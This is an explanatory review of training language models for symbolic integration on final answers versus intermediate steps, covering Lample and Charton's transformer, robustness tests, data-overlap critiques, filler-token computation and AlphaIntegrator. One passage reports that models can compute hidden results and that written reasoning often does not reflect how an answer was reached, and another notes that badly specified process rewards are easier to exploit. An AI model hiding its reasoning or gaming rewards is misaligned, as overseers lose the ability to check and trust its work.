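# Training language models on answers alone or on intermediate steps in symbolic mathematics

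## What is being compared

Symbolic mathematics, also known as computer algebra, is the exact manipulation of formulas: integrating a function, factoring a polynomial, or solving $x^2 = 2$ to get $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1.414. Mathematicians and engineers have long used symbolic engines, programs that rewrite formulas by fixed rules, for much of this work. Examples include SymPy, a free Python library, and larger programs such as Mathematica, which are called computer algebra systems. Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2025), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, call guaranteed exactness the "unique selling point" of such software, which often takes a long time to run as a result. Most of the machine-learning work they reviewed uses a trained model to guide an engine, for instance by choosing the order in which an algorithm processes its variables. A smaller body of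 work trains a model to write the result itself.

A model can write the result immediately after reading a problem, or it can work through intermediate steps first. Direct-answer training teaches it to write the result immediately, using question-answer pairs that contain only a problem and its final answer. *AlphaIntegrator* (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024), a paper on step-by-step integration, argues that fine-tuning language models on such pairs is "insufficient" for integration, and that in other settings "results without intermediate steps may be hard to verify". These two criticisms are independent, because whether an answer is correct doesn't determine how easy it is to check.

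### From a formula to a prediction

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. A formula is usually converted to a tree first and then to a sequence. The tree has numbers and variables at the ends of its branches, and operators and functions above them. For $17\cos(83x)$, the top of the tree is a multiplication with two branches, one leading to 17 and the other to the cosine. Below the cosine is another multiplication, with branches to 83 and $x$.

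Prefix notation flattens the tree by putting each operator before the things it operates on, so the formula becomes × 17 cos × 83 x. It needs no brackets because every operator takes a fixed number of expressions. The first × takes two, which can only be 17 and everything from "cos" onwards. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, treated integration as translation from one such sequence into another. They wrote an integer as a sign followed by its digits, so 17 becomes three tokens and the whole formula becomes ten. A model that receives numbers in this form has no built-in arithmetic, so it has to learn from examples that 30/39 reduces to 10/13.

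The network in this work is usually a transformer. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The central operation in each layer is attention. In a model that reads from left to right, attention computes for position $i$ a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it,

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j ,$$

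where $v_j$ is a vector derived from position $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain how the network gets these weights: it compares a "query" vector from position $i$ with a "key" vector from position $j$, and the better the match, the larger the weight. While producing the coefficient of an answer, the network can therefore draw on the tokens for 17 and 83 in the problem. The last layer yields a probability for every token that might come next. A decoding program picks one, appends it, and runs the network again.

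A language model has the same number of layers however hard the problem is. If it must begin its answer immediately, it has only those layers to compute the first token.

### Training and decoding

Training adjusts the weights of the network, the numbers that govern all these computations, so that the tokens in the training examples become more probable. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss. For a problem $x$ and a target sequence $y_1, \dots, y_T$ it is

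$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A target token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The loss covers only what stands in the target, so a question-answer pair contains no direct signal about how 17 and 83 came to form a fraction. It also compares symbols with symbols. The expression $\frac{34}{166}\sin(83x)$ is a correct integral of $17\cos(83x)$, but a model that prefers it to the reduced form in the training set pays for the difference.

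Pretraining applies this loss to enormous amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for some purpose. When that purpose is following instructions, the loss counts only the response and treats the instruction as given, as a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes. Many models for symbolic mathematics skip pretraining and start from random weights on millions of synthetic examples. Direct-answer training includes both fine-tuning and training from scratch, since the examples look the same, but a result about a small model trained from scratch does not automatically apply to a large pretrained one.

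The simplest way to get an answer from a trained model is to take the most probable token at every position. This can miss the most probable answer. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 but its best continuation only 0.3, while another has 0.4 and a continuation of 0.9. The greedy choice leads to a sequence with probability 0.18 and misses one with 0.36. Beam search avoids some of these misses by keeping the $k$ most probable partial sequences at each step, and it produces a ranked list of candidates. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, score such lists with Fail@k, the share of problems for which none of the top $k$ candidates is correct. If Fail@10 is much lower than Fail@1, the right answer was often on the list but not at the top, which helps only a user who can identify it.

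Reinforcement learning needs only a score, unlike cross-entropy training, which needs a target to imitate. The model produces its own attempts, a program assigns each a reward, and the training procedure makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up scores for the individual steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a program can verify answers, but they do not show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

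### One integral in four formats

Welleck and colleagues used $17\cos(83x)$ as a test problem. Its integral, omitting the arbitrary constant, is $\frac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$. The same problem gives quite different training examples depending on whether they include intermediate steps.

| Format | What the model learns to produce after $\int 17\cos(83x)\,dx$ |
|---|---|
| Question-answer pair | $\frac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$ |
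| Written steps | Let $u = 83x$, so $dx = du/83$. The integral becomes $\frac{17}{83}\int \cos u\,du = \frac{17}{83}\sin u$. Answer: $\frac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$ |
| Engine-executed steps | Apply the substitution rule to the integral, with $u = 83x$. (An engine carries this out, and its result opens the next example.) |
| Internalised steps | At the start of training, the written steps and the answer; later, less and less of the steps; at the end, only $\frac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$ |

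A model generates its written steps, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad, token by token, just as it generates the answer. It can make arithmetic mistakes in either.

With engine-executed steps, the model chooses each step and a program does the algebra. When the model chooses the substitution $u = 83x$, the engine differentiates $83x$, divides the integrand by 83 and returns $\int \frac{17}{83}\cos u\,du$. The model then chooses to move the constant outside the integral, and next to apply the rule for integrating a cosine. The engine returns $\frac{17}{83}\sin u$ and replaces $u$ with $83x$. Each of the three choices is a separate training example. In the format of Ünsal and colleagues, an example contains the current expression, the part of it to change, the name of a rule and the rule's parameters. The model is given the expression and learns to supply the rest. It never has to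 compute the fraction 17/83. If it proposes a rule that does not apply, the engine leaves the expression unchanged.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, developed the procedure for internalised steps. They tried it on multiplication and on school word problems, so the integral in the table is only an illustration of how it works. Write the tokens of the steps as $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and the answer as $y$. Training begins with the full written steps and then removes the first $s$ tokens of them, so that the loss becomes

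$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x),$$

with $s$ rising on a fixed schedule until no steps remain. "Let $u = 83x$" would disappear first and $\frac{17}{83}\sin u$ last. The examples in the final stage match question-answer pairs symbol for symbol. What differs is the set of weights from which that stage begins, since earlier stages have already shaped them with the steps in view.

### What intermediate steps can add

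"Using intermediate steps" combines three things that a method can supply separately, namely more information in the training data, more computation before the answer, and more places to catch an error. Deng and colleagues partly separated these. They wrote that steps supervise the model during training and serve as a scratchpad when it answers, and their procedure keeps the supervision but removes the written scratchpad.

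The opposite experiment keeps the extra tokens but removes their content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tests a small transformer on whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, modulo 10. Models that had to answer immediately failed, even with five times as many training steps, while those given a row of meaningless dots between the problem and the answer reached 100% accuracy. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can process different pairs of strings in parallel.

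Two findings limit what dots can do. The first is that models had difficulty learning to use them. Training worked when the data mixed dot examples with examples that spelled out every pairwise sum. Ordinary chains of thought, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, were not enough. So even here the extra computation was of little use until the training data included examples of a suitable way to divide up the work. The second limit is theoretical. Dots help only with work that can be done in parallel, because no dot records a result for the next one to use. A transformer with any polynomial number of dots stays within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates. A long enough chain of written steps can take it beyond that class, because each written result becomes input for the next pass through the layers, so the network's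 fixed depth no longer limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence.

Pfau and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sachan and by Lanham and colleagues in which commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from dots used as filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics tests. But *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports hidden multi-step computation over filler tokens in two larger, frontier-scale models. Its unsupervised method decoded the model's internal state at the filler positions and found the expected intermediate value among the top two tokens in 35 to 85% of examples, depending on the model and the task. A current model that gives only an answer may therefore have computed intermediate results without writing them out.

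Written steps help someone find a mistake, provided that a person or a program reads them, but hidden results of that sort and internalised steps do not. An engine can also reject an invalid step when the model proposes it. Pfau and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what goes on inside the network, but it matters less for mathematics, because a valid derivation establishes its conclusion however the network produced it.

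### Checking an answer and checking a derivation

A final-answer check looks only at the answer. For an integral, this means differentiating the answer and comparing the result with the original function. For example, $\frac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$ is a correct integral of $17\cos(83x)$ because its derivative is $17\cos(83x)$. The direct-answer model that Welleck and colleagues tested gave $\frac{1}{17}\sin(83x)$, whose derivative is $\frac{83}{17}\cos(83x)$, or about $4.9\cos(83x)$, so differentiating reveals the error without any intermediate steps from the model. The check can be inconclusive, because a program has to decide whether two differently written formulas are equal and sometimes runs out of time. Welleck and colleagues counted those cases in the model's favour.

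A step check tests whether each step follows from the ones before it, and it can disagree with a final-answer check. Suppose a derivation wrongly puts $dx = 83\,du$, which leads to $17 \cdot 83 \sin u$, and a second slip in the last line turns the product into the quotient $\frac{17}{83}$. The derivation passes the final-answer check because the two errors cancel, but it fails the step check. Such cases are one reason researchers collect correctness labels for individual steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reviews that work and reports that these labels often reveal errors that are "invisible from final answers". The labels take a lot of work to produce. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) observes that either a human expert has to evaluate every step or a formal verifier has to check every inference, even when the whole text is visible.

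How much this matters depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs the integral of $17\cos(83x)$ loses nothing if the two errors cancel. A proof has no separate answer to check, because the derivation is what the user asked for. The second claim of Ünsal and colleagues is most likely to be right for problems between these cases, which have a definite answer but no known check as quick as differentiation.

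## Predicting antiderivatives in one pass

An antiderivative of a function $f$ is a function whose derivative is $f$. Students learn to find one by applying rules in sequence, and the general method, the Risch algorithm, takes more than 100 pages to describe in full. Lample and Charton instead trained a transformer on question-answer pairs alone, and it solved more of their test problems than Mathematica did. They expected this to work because integration partly depends on recognising patterns. For example, someone who sees $yy'(y^2+1)^{-1/2}$ can guess that the answer will contain $\sqrt{y^2+1}$.

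### Making problems that have answers

Training takes millions of pairs of functions and antiderivatives, which are hard to produce because most complicated functions have no antiderivative expressible in elementary functions. Even $e^{x^2}$ has none. Lample and Charton therefore used three methods to generate random problems with known answers.

All three start from random expression trees that combine $x$ and nonzero integers from −5 to 5. Each tree has up to 15 operators and functions, drawn from the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as exp, log and sin.

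Forward generation passes a random function to SymPy. If SymPy finds the integral, the function and its integral are added to the training set. Otherwise, the function is discarded. For example, SymPy integrates $\arccos x$ to $x\arccos x - \sqrt{1-x^2}$. The method is slow for large expressions, and it only yields problems that SymPy can already solve.

Backward generation chooses the answer first and differentiates it to get the problem. From the answer $x\tan^2 x$, the product rule gives

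$$\left(\frac{2x}{\cos^2 x} + \tan x\right)\tan x ,$$

and the training example asks for the integral of that. Differentiation always works and takes almost no time, so this method needs no integration engine. It does miss some simple problems. To produce $x^3\sin x$ as a problem, the generator would have to come up with $-x^3\cos x + 3x^2\sin x + 6x\cos x - 6\sin x$ by chance.

Generation by integration by parts fills some of these gaps. It takes two random functions $F$ and $G$, with derivatives $f$ and $g$, and uses the rule

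$$\int Fg\,dx = FG - \int fG\,dx .$$

If the training set already contains the integral of $fG$, integration by parts gives the integral of $Fg$, and $Fg$ becomes a new problem. For example, if $F = x+\sqrt2$ and $G=\tan x$, their derivatives are $f = 1$ and $g = 1/\cos^2 x$, and the integral of $fG = \tan x$ is $-\log(\cos x)$. The new problem is $(x+\sqrt2)/\cos^2 x$, and its answer is $(x+\sqrt2)\tan x + \log(\cos x)$.

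The three methods produce problems of very different shapes:

| Method | Training pairs | Average problem length (tokens) | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 19 | 50 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70 | 21 |
| By parts | 20 million | 18 | 26 |

### Accuracy, and the comparison with Mathematica

The model was small, with six layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. Larger versions did no better. To score it, Lample and Charton differentiated every candidate from the beam search and counted a problem as solved if any derivative matched the original function. Accuracy with a beam of 50 therefore measures the network combined with a program that checks up to 50 answers. They held back 5,000 problems of each type for testing. They also trained models in the same way on differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives.

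| Test problems | Beam 1 | Beam 10 | Beam 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals, forward | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Integrals, backward | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Integrals, by parts | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| First-order differential equations | 77.6% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| Second-order differential equations | 43.0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

The comparison with commercial systems used 500 backward-generated integrals, because forward-generated ones are by construction limited to problems that a symbolic engine has already solved. The model solved 98.4% of the integrals with one candidate answer per integral and 99.6% with ten. Mathematica solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%.

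Mathematica had 30 seconds per problem, while the model typically took less than one second. Mathematica ran out of time on 3.2% of the problems and failed on another 12.8%. Extending the limit to three minutes raised its score only to 84.6%, with 1.6% still unfinished, so Lample and Charton estimated that unlimited time would raise it to at most 86.2%.

One of the problems that defeated both Mathematica and Matlab was

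$$\frac{16x^3 - 42x^2 + 2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8+112x^7-204x^6+28x^5-x^4+1}} .$$

The polynomial under the root equals $1-(4x^4-14x^3+x^2)^2$, and the answer is $\arcsin(4x^4-14x^3+x^2)$. Mathematica also finds this answer once someone rewrites the polynomial that way. The model gave it as its first candidate without that rewriting.

A model trained only on forward data, whose answers all came from SymPy, also sometimes generalized to functions that SymPy could not integrate. One example is $x^2(\tan^2 x+1)+2x\tan x+1$, which integrates to $x^2\tan x + x$.

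Models trained on one kind of problem generalized poorly to the other. The same forward-trained model solved only 17.2% of the backward test problems, even with 50 candidates for each. A backward-trained model solved 27.5% of the forward ones.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
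| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

*(All figures with a beam of 50.)*

Lample and Charton attribute this to the lengths of the problems and answers. Backward generation yields long problems with short answers, so a model trained on it learns that integration shortens expressions, and then fails on a function like $x^5\sin x$. They saw this as a consequence of how they generated the data, and the last row supports them, because adding the missing kinds of problem largely removes the gap. But the rules of integration are the same in all three test sets, so a model that had learned them from the backward data would have had much less trouble with the forward problems. Adding data also repairs only the gaps that somebody has noticed.

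### Changing the numbers in a solved problem

Welleck and colleagues looked for other gaps in the published model trained on all three kinds of data. They scored it with Fail@k, the share of problems with no correct answer among the top $k$ candidates. An accuracy of 99.4% with a beam of 10 is therefore a Fail@10 of 0.6%.

Their first test put random whole-number coefficients up to 100 into very simple functions. For functions with two coefficients they drew 1,000 pairs.

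| Problem | What happens to the coefficients | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1\ln(k_2x)$ | copied unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $k_1x$ | $k_1/2$ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $k_1x^{42}$ | $k_1/43$ | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| $k_1e^{k_2x}$ | $k_1/k_2$ | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| $k_1\sin(k_2x)$ | $-k_1/k_2$ | 29.7% | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| $k_1\cos(k_2x)$ | $k_1/k_2$ | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
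| $k_1\tan(k_2x)$ | $-k_1/k_2$ | 24.2% | 17.4% | 13.9% |

The model copies and halves coefficients without error but makes mistakes when dividing by any other number. It integrated $26x^{42}$ correctly as $\frac{26}{43}x^{43}$ but turned $88x^{42}$ into $8x^{43}$.

For $17\cos(83x)$, the model answered $\frac{1}{17}\sin(83x)$ instead of $\frac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$. Only the fraction is wrong, and because $\frac{17}{83}$ is already in lowest terms, the model only had to copy the two numbers into the right places. It gave the same answer for $13\cos(83x)$. Yet for $30\cos(39x)$ it reduced the fraction correctly and answered $\frac{10}{13}\sin(39x)$.

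Rarity in the training data is a plausible reason. The random trees contain no integer larger than 5, so a number like 83 enters the data only when simplification or a calculus rule produces it from smaller ones. Welleck and colleagues sampled the training set and found that 99.4% of its positive integers were below 100, so the tested range was covered in general, but there are thousands of possible pairs of coefficients for the cosine alone. They suspect that even a very large random training set contains too few examples of each type of problem to determine the rule behind it, so a network can fit the examples with something more complicated.

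The results on constants suggest the same thing. One of the simplest rules of integration is that a constant $k$ integrates to $kx$. The model integrated −103 correctly, but for −104 it wrote $x^2+2x-(x+25)^2$, which simplifies to $-48x-625$ and has the derivative −48.

The model also failed on variants of harder problems. Welleck and colleagues took held-out problems that it had solved and multiplied each by a whole number, and its first attempt then failed on 16.3% of them. It failed on only 3.3% when they instead added $e^x$ to the solved problems, and on 5.3% when they added $\ln x$.

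### Sums, longer expressions and larger numbers

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so someone who knows this rule and can integrate two functions separately can also integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues tested whether the model could do this. They took functions that it integrated correctly and added them in groups of two, three and four, making 1,000 sums of each size. The first figure in each cell below is Fail@1 and the second is Fail@50.

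| Parts of the sum | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers such as $x^{209}$ or $x^{1/606}$ | 84.9% / 70.8% | 99.5% / 91.3% | 99.8% / 86.2% |
| Simple functions with coefficients | 29.2% / 8.6% | 61.0% / 23.8% | 60.0% / 23.1% |
| Held-out test problems | 15.0% / 6.8% | 43.6% / 21.5% | 79.2% / 52.5% |

The model could integrate $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ separately, but it answered $\frac{1}{205}x^{205}$ when given their sum. The top row probably overstates the model's weakness, since the exponents went up to 1,000 and numbers that large are scarce in the training data. The bottom row is the fairer test because its parts came from the same source as the training problems, and Welleck and colleagues used only short ones so that the sums would not be unusually long. When a sum had four parts, each of which the model could solve on its own, its first answer was wrong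 almost four times out of five.

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, anticipated this kind of weakness. He pointed out that the training data would never include the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward one, so nobody had tested such sums.

These failures are hard to attribute to a lack of computation, because the model writes its answer token by token and so has about as many passes through its layers for each term of a sum as it would have for that term alone. What the model learned from its training pairs matters more here than the limit on what a network can do before its first token. The failures are therefore evidence against this training set at least as much as against leaving out the steps. Welleck and colleagues did not train a model with steps for comparison, though Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev later compared the robustness of their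 step-by-step system with that of direct prediction.

Accuracy declined more steadily with length. The training trees had at most 15 operators and functions, and on new problems of that size the first answer was wrong 1.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 10.7% when the limit was 20, 37.1% at 30 and 59.2% at 35. Checking ten candidates reduced the error rate at 35 only to 49.0%. With larger coefficients, the failure rate on some of the simple functions approached 100%.

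Welleck and colleagues also automated the search for failures with a genetic algorithm called SAGGA. It starts from a few seed problems and mutates their expression trees, for example by replacing a number or adding a term. It scores the mutants, favouring those that the model gets wrong and that meet a further requirement, such as being short. Then it groups the best ones by similarity and picks new seeds from every group to keep the collection varied. In its general setting, it collected 1,000 failures in three rounds of about four minutes each on one graphics processor.

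Many of the failures had $x$ in an exponent. The model integrated $30^x$ correctly, but for $119^x$ it wrote $119^{x-1}$ instead of $119^x/\ln 119$. Other failures involved integrals it could not have learned to solve. For example, the integral of $\sin(4x)/x$ requires a special function called the sine integral, which was not in the training data, and the model gave a formula containing only ordinary functions.

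### Why more candidates hide the problem

A wrong first answer can come from a search error or a model error. In a search error, the network gives a correct answer the highest probability, but beam search fails to find it. In a model error, the network gives a wrong answer a higher probability than any correct one, so even a perfect search would return a wrong answer.

To tell search errors from model errors, Welleck and colleagues widened the beam to 500 on problems of the form $k_1e^{k_2x}$. When a correct answer was among the 500 candidates, it often ranked near the bottom. The top candidate had an average probability of about 0.92, and the last had 0.0000035. When no candidate was correct, the failure was a model error made with very high confidence. The top candidate averaged 0.94, and the whole list covered more than 99.4% of the total probability, leaving less than 0.6% for all other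 answers, including every correct one.

They ran a similar comparison on forward test problems that the model had failed. When the first candidate was wrong, the reference answer had a lower probability than that candidate in 91.6% of cases. When all ten candidates were wrong, it had a lower probability than even the tenth in 65.2% of cases. This also suggests that most of these cases were not search errors, though a few might be, because the comparison covers only one way of writing each answer and the search may have missed a different correct form.

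Checking more candidates still helps a user. On the exponential problems, the failure rate fell from roughly 30% with one candidate to about 3% with 500, and for the cosine it fell to 0.1%. But these low failure rates overstate how well the model learned such integrals. It had put most of its probability on a wrong answer, and the derivative test picked out a correct one to which the model had assigned very low probability.

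The price is time. With $N$ problems, $k$ candidates each and a limit of $t$ seconds per check, the worst case is $ktN$ seconds. For the 3,000 sums of powers and a limit of one second:

| Candidates per problem | Time SymPy took | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 28 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 50 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 41.7 hours |

Most of the sums remained unsolved even after all that checking. Random sampling could not replace beam search, because the model assigns so much probability to a few answers that the samples keep repeating them. In one trial on the exponential problems, 500 samples contained only 14 different sequences.

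### What the test sets left out

Davis called the original result "an impressive accomplishment, as far as it goes", and most of his review is about how far that is. His main objection concerns the 500 problems in the comparison with Mathematica. A derivative is usually much longer than the function it comes from. For example, differentiating $\sin(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))$ gives

$$\cos(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))\cdot\cos(\sin(\sin x))\cdot\cos(\sin x)\cdot\cos x .$$

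Backward generation produces long functions with short antiderivatives, and the model is extremely good at integrating them. Davis saw no reason for Mathematica's developers to have prioritized such an odd class of problems.

Davis also listed problems that the test could not contain. The integral of $\sin^2(e^{e^x})+\cos^2(e^{e^x})$ is $x$, because the function equals 1 everywhere. Neither backward generation nor generation by parts can produce such a problem, and forward generation would produce one only by an extraordinary accident. Charton confirmed to him that the system did not simplify its input and so could not have solved it. Davis thought this would be easy to fix. The training data also had no symbolic constants, so the system could not integrate $1/(x^2+a^2)$, a standard school exercise. In the comparison, an answer from Mathematica that used special functions counted as a failure.

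The most important practical objection is that the model always outputs an answer. Most complicated functions have no elementary antiderivative, so its answer for those must be wrong, whereas Mathematica would presumably return no answer or run out of time. A user can reject wrong answers by differentiating them and comparing the result with the original function, though no program can tell in every case whether two expressions are equal. Davis concluded that the system depends on symbolic engines throughout, both to make its training data and to check its answers. Lample and Charton concluded much the same and suggested adding neural components to the existing systems.

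Another criticism is that the test problems were too similar to the training problems. In a later update to *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019), Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues examined the published data. They replaced every digit with the same placeholder, ignored the difference between plus and minus signs, and counted how many test problems then had a match in the training set. They found matches for 25% of backward problems, 65% of forward problems and 76% of problems generated using integration by parts. Shafiq and colleagues, whose survey gives the highest figure as 74%, think this casts serious doubt on the testing method. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) treats the overlap as data leakage, in which the training data reveal what a test is supposed to measure, and proposes new ways to generate problems.

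The overlap between training and test problems can't account for the high scores. Backward problems have the least overlap and the highest accuracy. Even if all of the model's first-candidate errors on them, 1.6% of the total, fell on the 75% of problems without a near-duplicate, its accuracy on those would still be about 98%. The same calculation gives at least 82% for forward problems and 87% for those made by parts. Near-duplicates aren't easy for this model either, since the tests with coefficients show that changing a constant often makes it fail. The more serious weakness is that the training and test problems come from the same generators, so they share many other regularities that counting duplicates would not reveal. For example, Davis noted that a differentiation program always writes the factors of a product in the same order, and that the model may rely on this.

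Later models scored even higher. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, reached 98.80% with one model and 99.79% with several combined, again judging each answer by its derivative. But the model that Welleck and colleagues easily made fail had also scored above 95% on all of its own test sets, so scores like these don't show whether a model is robust. An independent set of problems would be more informative. Shafiq and colleagues note that the field has no agreed benchmark, although more than 72,000 problems already exist for Rubi, a rule-based integration system.

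Direct-answer training still achieved a lot here. A six-layer network with no built-in knowledge of calculus found antiderivatives that Mathematica missed, usually in under a second, and a program can normally check whether its answers to these problems are correct. Question-answer pairs were enough for a user who has such a checker and problems of the right kind, but they did not teach the network rules that it would apply to every number and every sum.

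### Current language models and several integrals at once

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, ran a similar-looking test on current models, but with a different task. They wrote 1,000 integrals with random coefficients and gave them to seven open-weight language models, either one at a time or six in the same prompt. Each integral needed its own answer, so the models never had to integrate a sum of the six. The models were also general-purpose and wrote out their reasoning before answering.

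The models solved 98.3% of the integrals on average when given one per prompt. With six per prompt, accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. The four Qwen3 and Qwen3.8 models each lost at most one point, while the weakest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fell from 93.7% to 86.7%.

The 2019 model had trouble with random coefficients, which these models handle well. That doesn't prove that the written steps made the difference, because these models are also far larger and have been trained on enormous amounts of other text. The drop in their accuracy when they are given several integrals at once is more informative. With six integrals in the prompt, the models wrote an average of 61% fewer tokens per integral. Across all their datasets, Li and colleagues found that the length of the reasoning on each task is roughly proportional to $k^{m}$, where $k$ is the number of tasks in the prompt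 and $m$ is typically about −0.54, and that the tasks that normally take the longest reasoning are affected most. When they gave a model a single task and cut its reasoning off at the length it had used in a group, accuracy usually fell even further. So at least some of the written work helps these models get the answer right.

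## Choosing integration rules for a symbolic engine

A symbolic engine easily handles the fractions that Lample and Charton's model could not, and it divides 17 by 83 correctly every time. Engines are weaker at deciding what to try next. SymPy has a routine that integrates step by step, as a student would, but it tries rules in a fixed order set by its developers. It can spend a lot of time on branches that cannot succeed, and it fails to solve some easy integrals. In AlphaIntegrator, by Ünsal and colleagues, a small transformer chooses each step and a symbolic engine carries it out.

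### What the engine does

At each step, the model outputs an action and the part of the expression to change, and the engine returns the result and indicates whether anything changed. Of the 45 actions, about twenty directly integrate a standard form, such as $\sin x$, $1/x$ or $1/\sqrt{1-x^2}$. Seven restructure the problem by splitting a sum, moving a constant outside the integral, expanding or canceling terms, breaking up a fraction, substituting a new variable, or integrating by parts. The rest rewrite trigonometric and hyperbolic functions, for instance $\tan x$ as $\sin x/\cos x$.

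Most actions need only a name, but substitution and integration by parts also need functions as parameters. The model can propose any function, so the number of possible moves is unlimited even though the list of actions is short.

Substitution shows how much the engine takes over. Given

$$\int x(4x+\log x-2)\,dx ,$$

the model might propose the substitution $y=\log x$. The engine differentiates $\log x$ to get $1/x$ and divides the integrand by it. It then writes $y$ wherever $\log x$ occurs, solves for $x=e^y$ to replace every remaining $x$, and returns

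$$\int (y+4e^y-2)\,e^{2y}\,dy .$$

The model contributed the word "substitution" and the expression $\log x$. The engine also stores the definition of $y$ and replaces $y$ with $\log x$ once no integral in $y$ remains.

### Training on single steps

To get training data, Ünsal and colleagues generated about five million random expressions and passed them to SymPy's step-by-step routine. They translated each solution it found into a series of engine actions. They then added more solutions with Lample and Charton's integration-by-parts method, modified to reuse the steps of a known integral as well as its answer. The final dataset contains 42.5 million steps from 4.9 million expressions. Solutions average 8.7 steps, and the longest has 53.

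Each step became a separate line of training text, and the lines went into the training set in random order. One of the paper's examples comes from the integral of $\cos(x+\tan 2+e)$:

| Part of the line | Content |
|---|---|
| Expression | $\int\cos(x+\tan 2+e)\,dx$ |
| Subexpression to change | $\int\cos(x+\tan 2+e)\,dx$ |
| Rule | Substitution |
| Parameters | $y$ and $x+\tan 2+e$ |

The engine would turn this into $\int\cos y\,dy$, but that result doesn't appear in the line. The model therefore isn't trained to compute the result of each step, and it doesn't need to be, because the engine does that.

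The model is also small, with six layers and 10 million parameters, and was trained on a single graphics processor. Its vocabulary has 128 tokens, including one for each rule. Larger versions performed no better.

### One integral through the loop

SymPy's step-by-step routine failed on $\int x\cosh x\,dx$, because its heuristic for integration by parts never tried that case. AlphaIntegrator's actions can solve it in two steps. When the model reads the integral, beam search produces five candidate actions. Suppose, for illustration, that these are three of them:

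| Candidate action | What the engine returns |
|---|---|
| Apply the rule for integrating $\cosh x$ | No change, because of the extra factor $x$ |
| By parts, with $u=\cosh x$ and $dv=x\,dx$ | $\frac{x^2}{2}\cosh x-\int\frac{x^2}{2}\sinh x\,dx$ |
| By parts, with $u=x$ and $dv=\cosh x\,dx$ | $x\sinh x-\int\sinh x\,dx$ |

The search program discards the first candidate. It ranks the new expressions by the probability that the model assigned to the actions that produced them, and continues from the highest-ranked one. If that is $x\sinh x-\int\sinh x\,dx$, the model takes it as input and selects the remaining integral and the rule for $\sinh x$. The engine then returns $x\sinh x-\cosh x$. The loop ends because no integral sign is left.

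The model might instead have integrated $\int x\cosh x\,dx$ by parts with $u=\cosh x$ and $dv=x\,dx$, which is just as correct but makes the problem harder. A second integration by parts, with $u=x^2/2$ and $dv=\sinh x\,dx$, would then lead back to the original integral. To avoid such loops, the engine records each expression it reaches. When it reaches one again, it backtracks and tries another branch.

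A bad choice therefore slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong. Every expression in the search is equal to the original integral, so the first branch with no integral sign left gives a correct antiderivative, and there is no need to check it by differentiating. If no branch finishes in time, AlphaIntegrator gives no answer, whereas Lample and Charton's model always gives one.

The rules also include some special functions, such as the exponential integral. For $e^{x^2}/x$, the substitution $u=x^2$ gives $\frac12\int e^u/u\,du$, which one of the 45 actions evaluates as an exponential integral. AlphaIntegrator found the solution with its first candidates.

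### Accuracy and search effort

Ünsal and colleagues held back 10,000 expressions for testing. They gave AlphaIntegrator 10 seconds for each expression and SymPy 120. They also gave 1,000 of the expressions, chosen at random, to GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model from OpenAI, and judged it only on its final answers.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AlphaIntegrator | 87.3% (± 0.3) |
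| SymPy | 83.3% (± 0.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% (± 1.5) |

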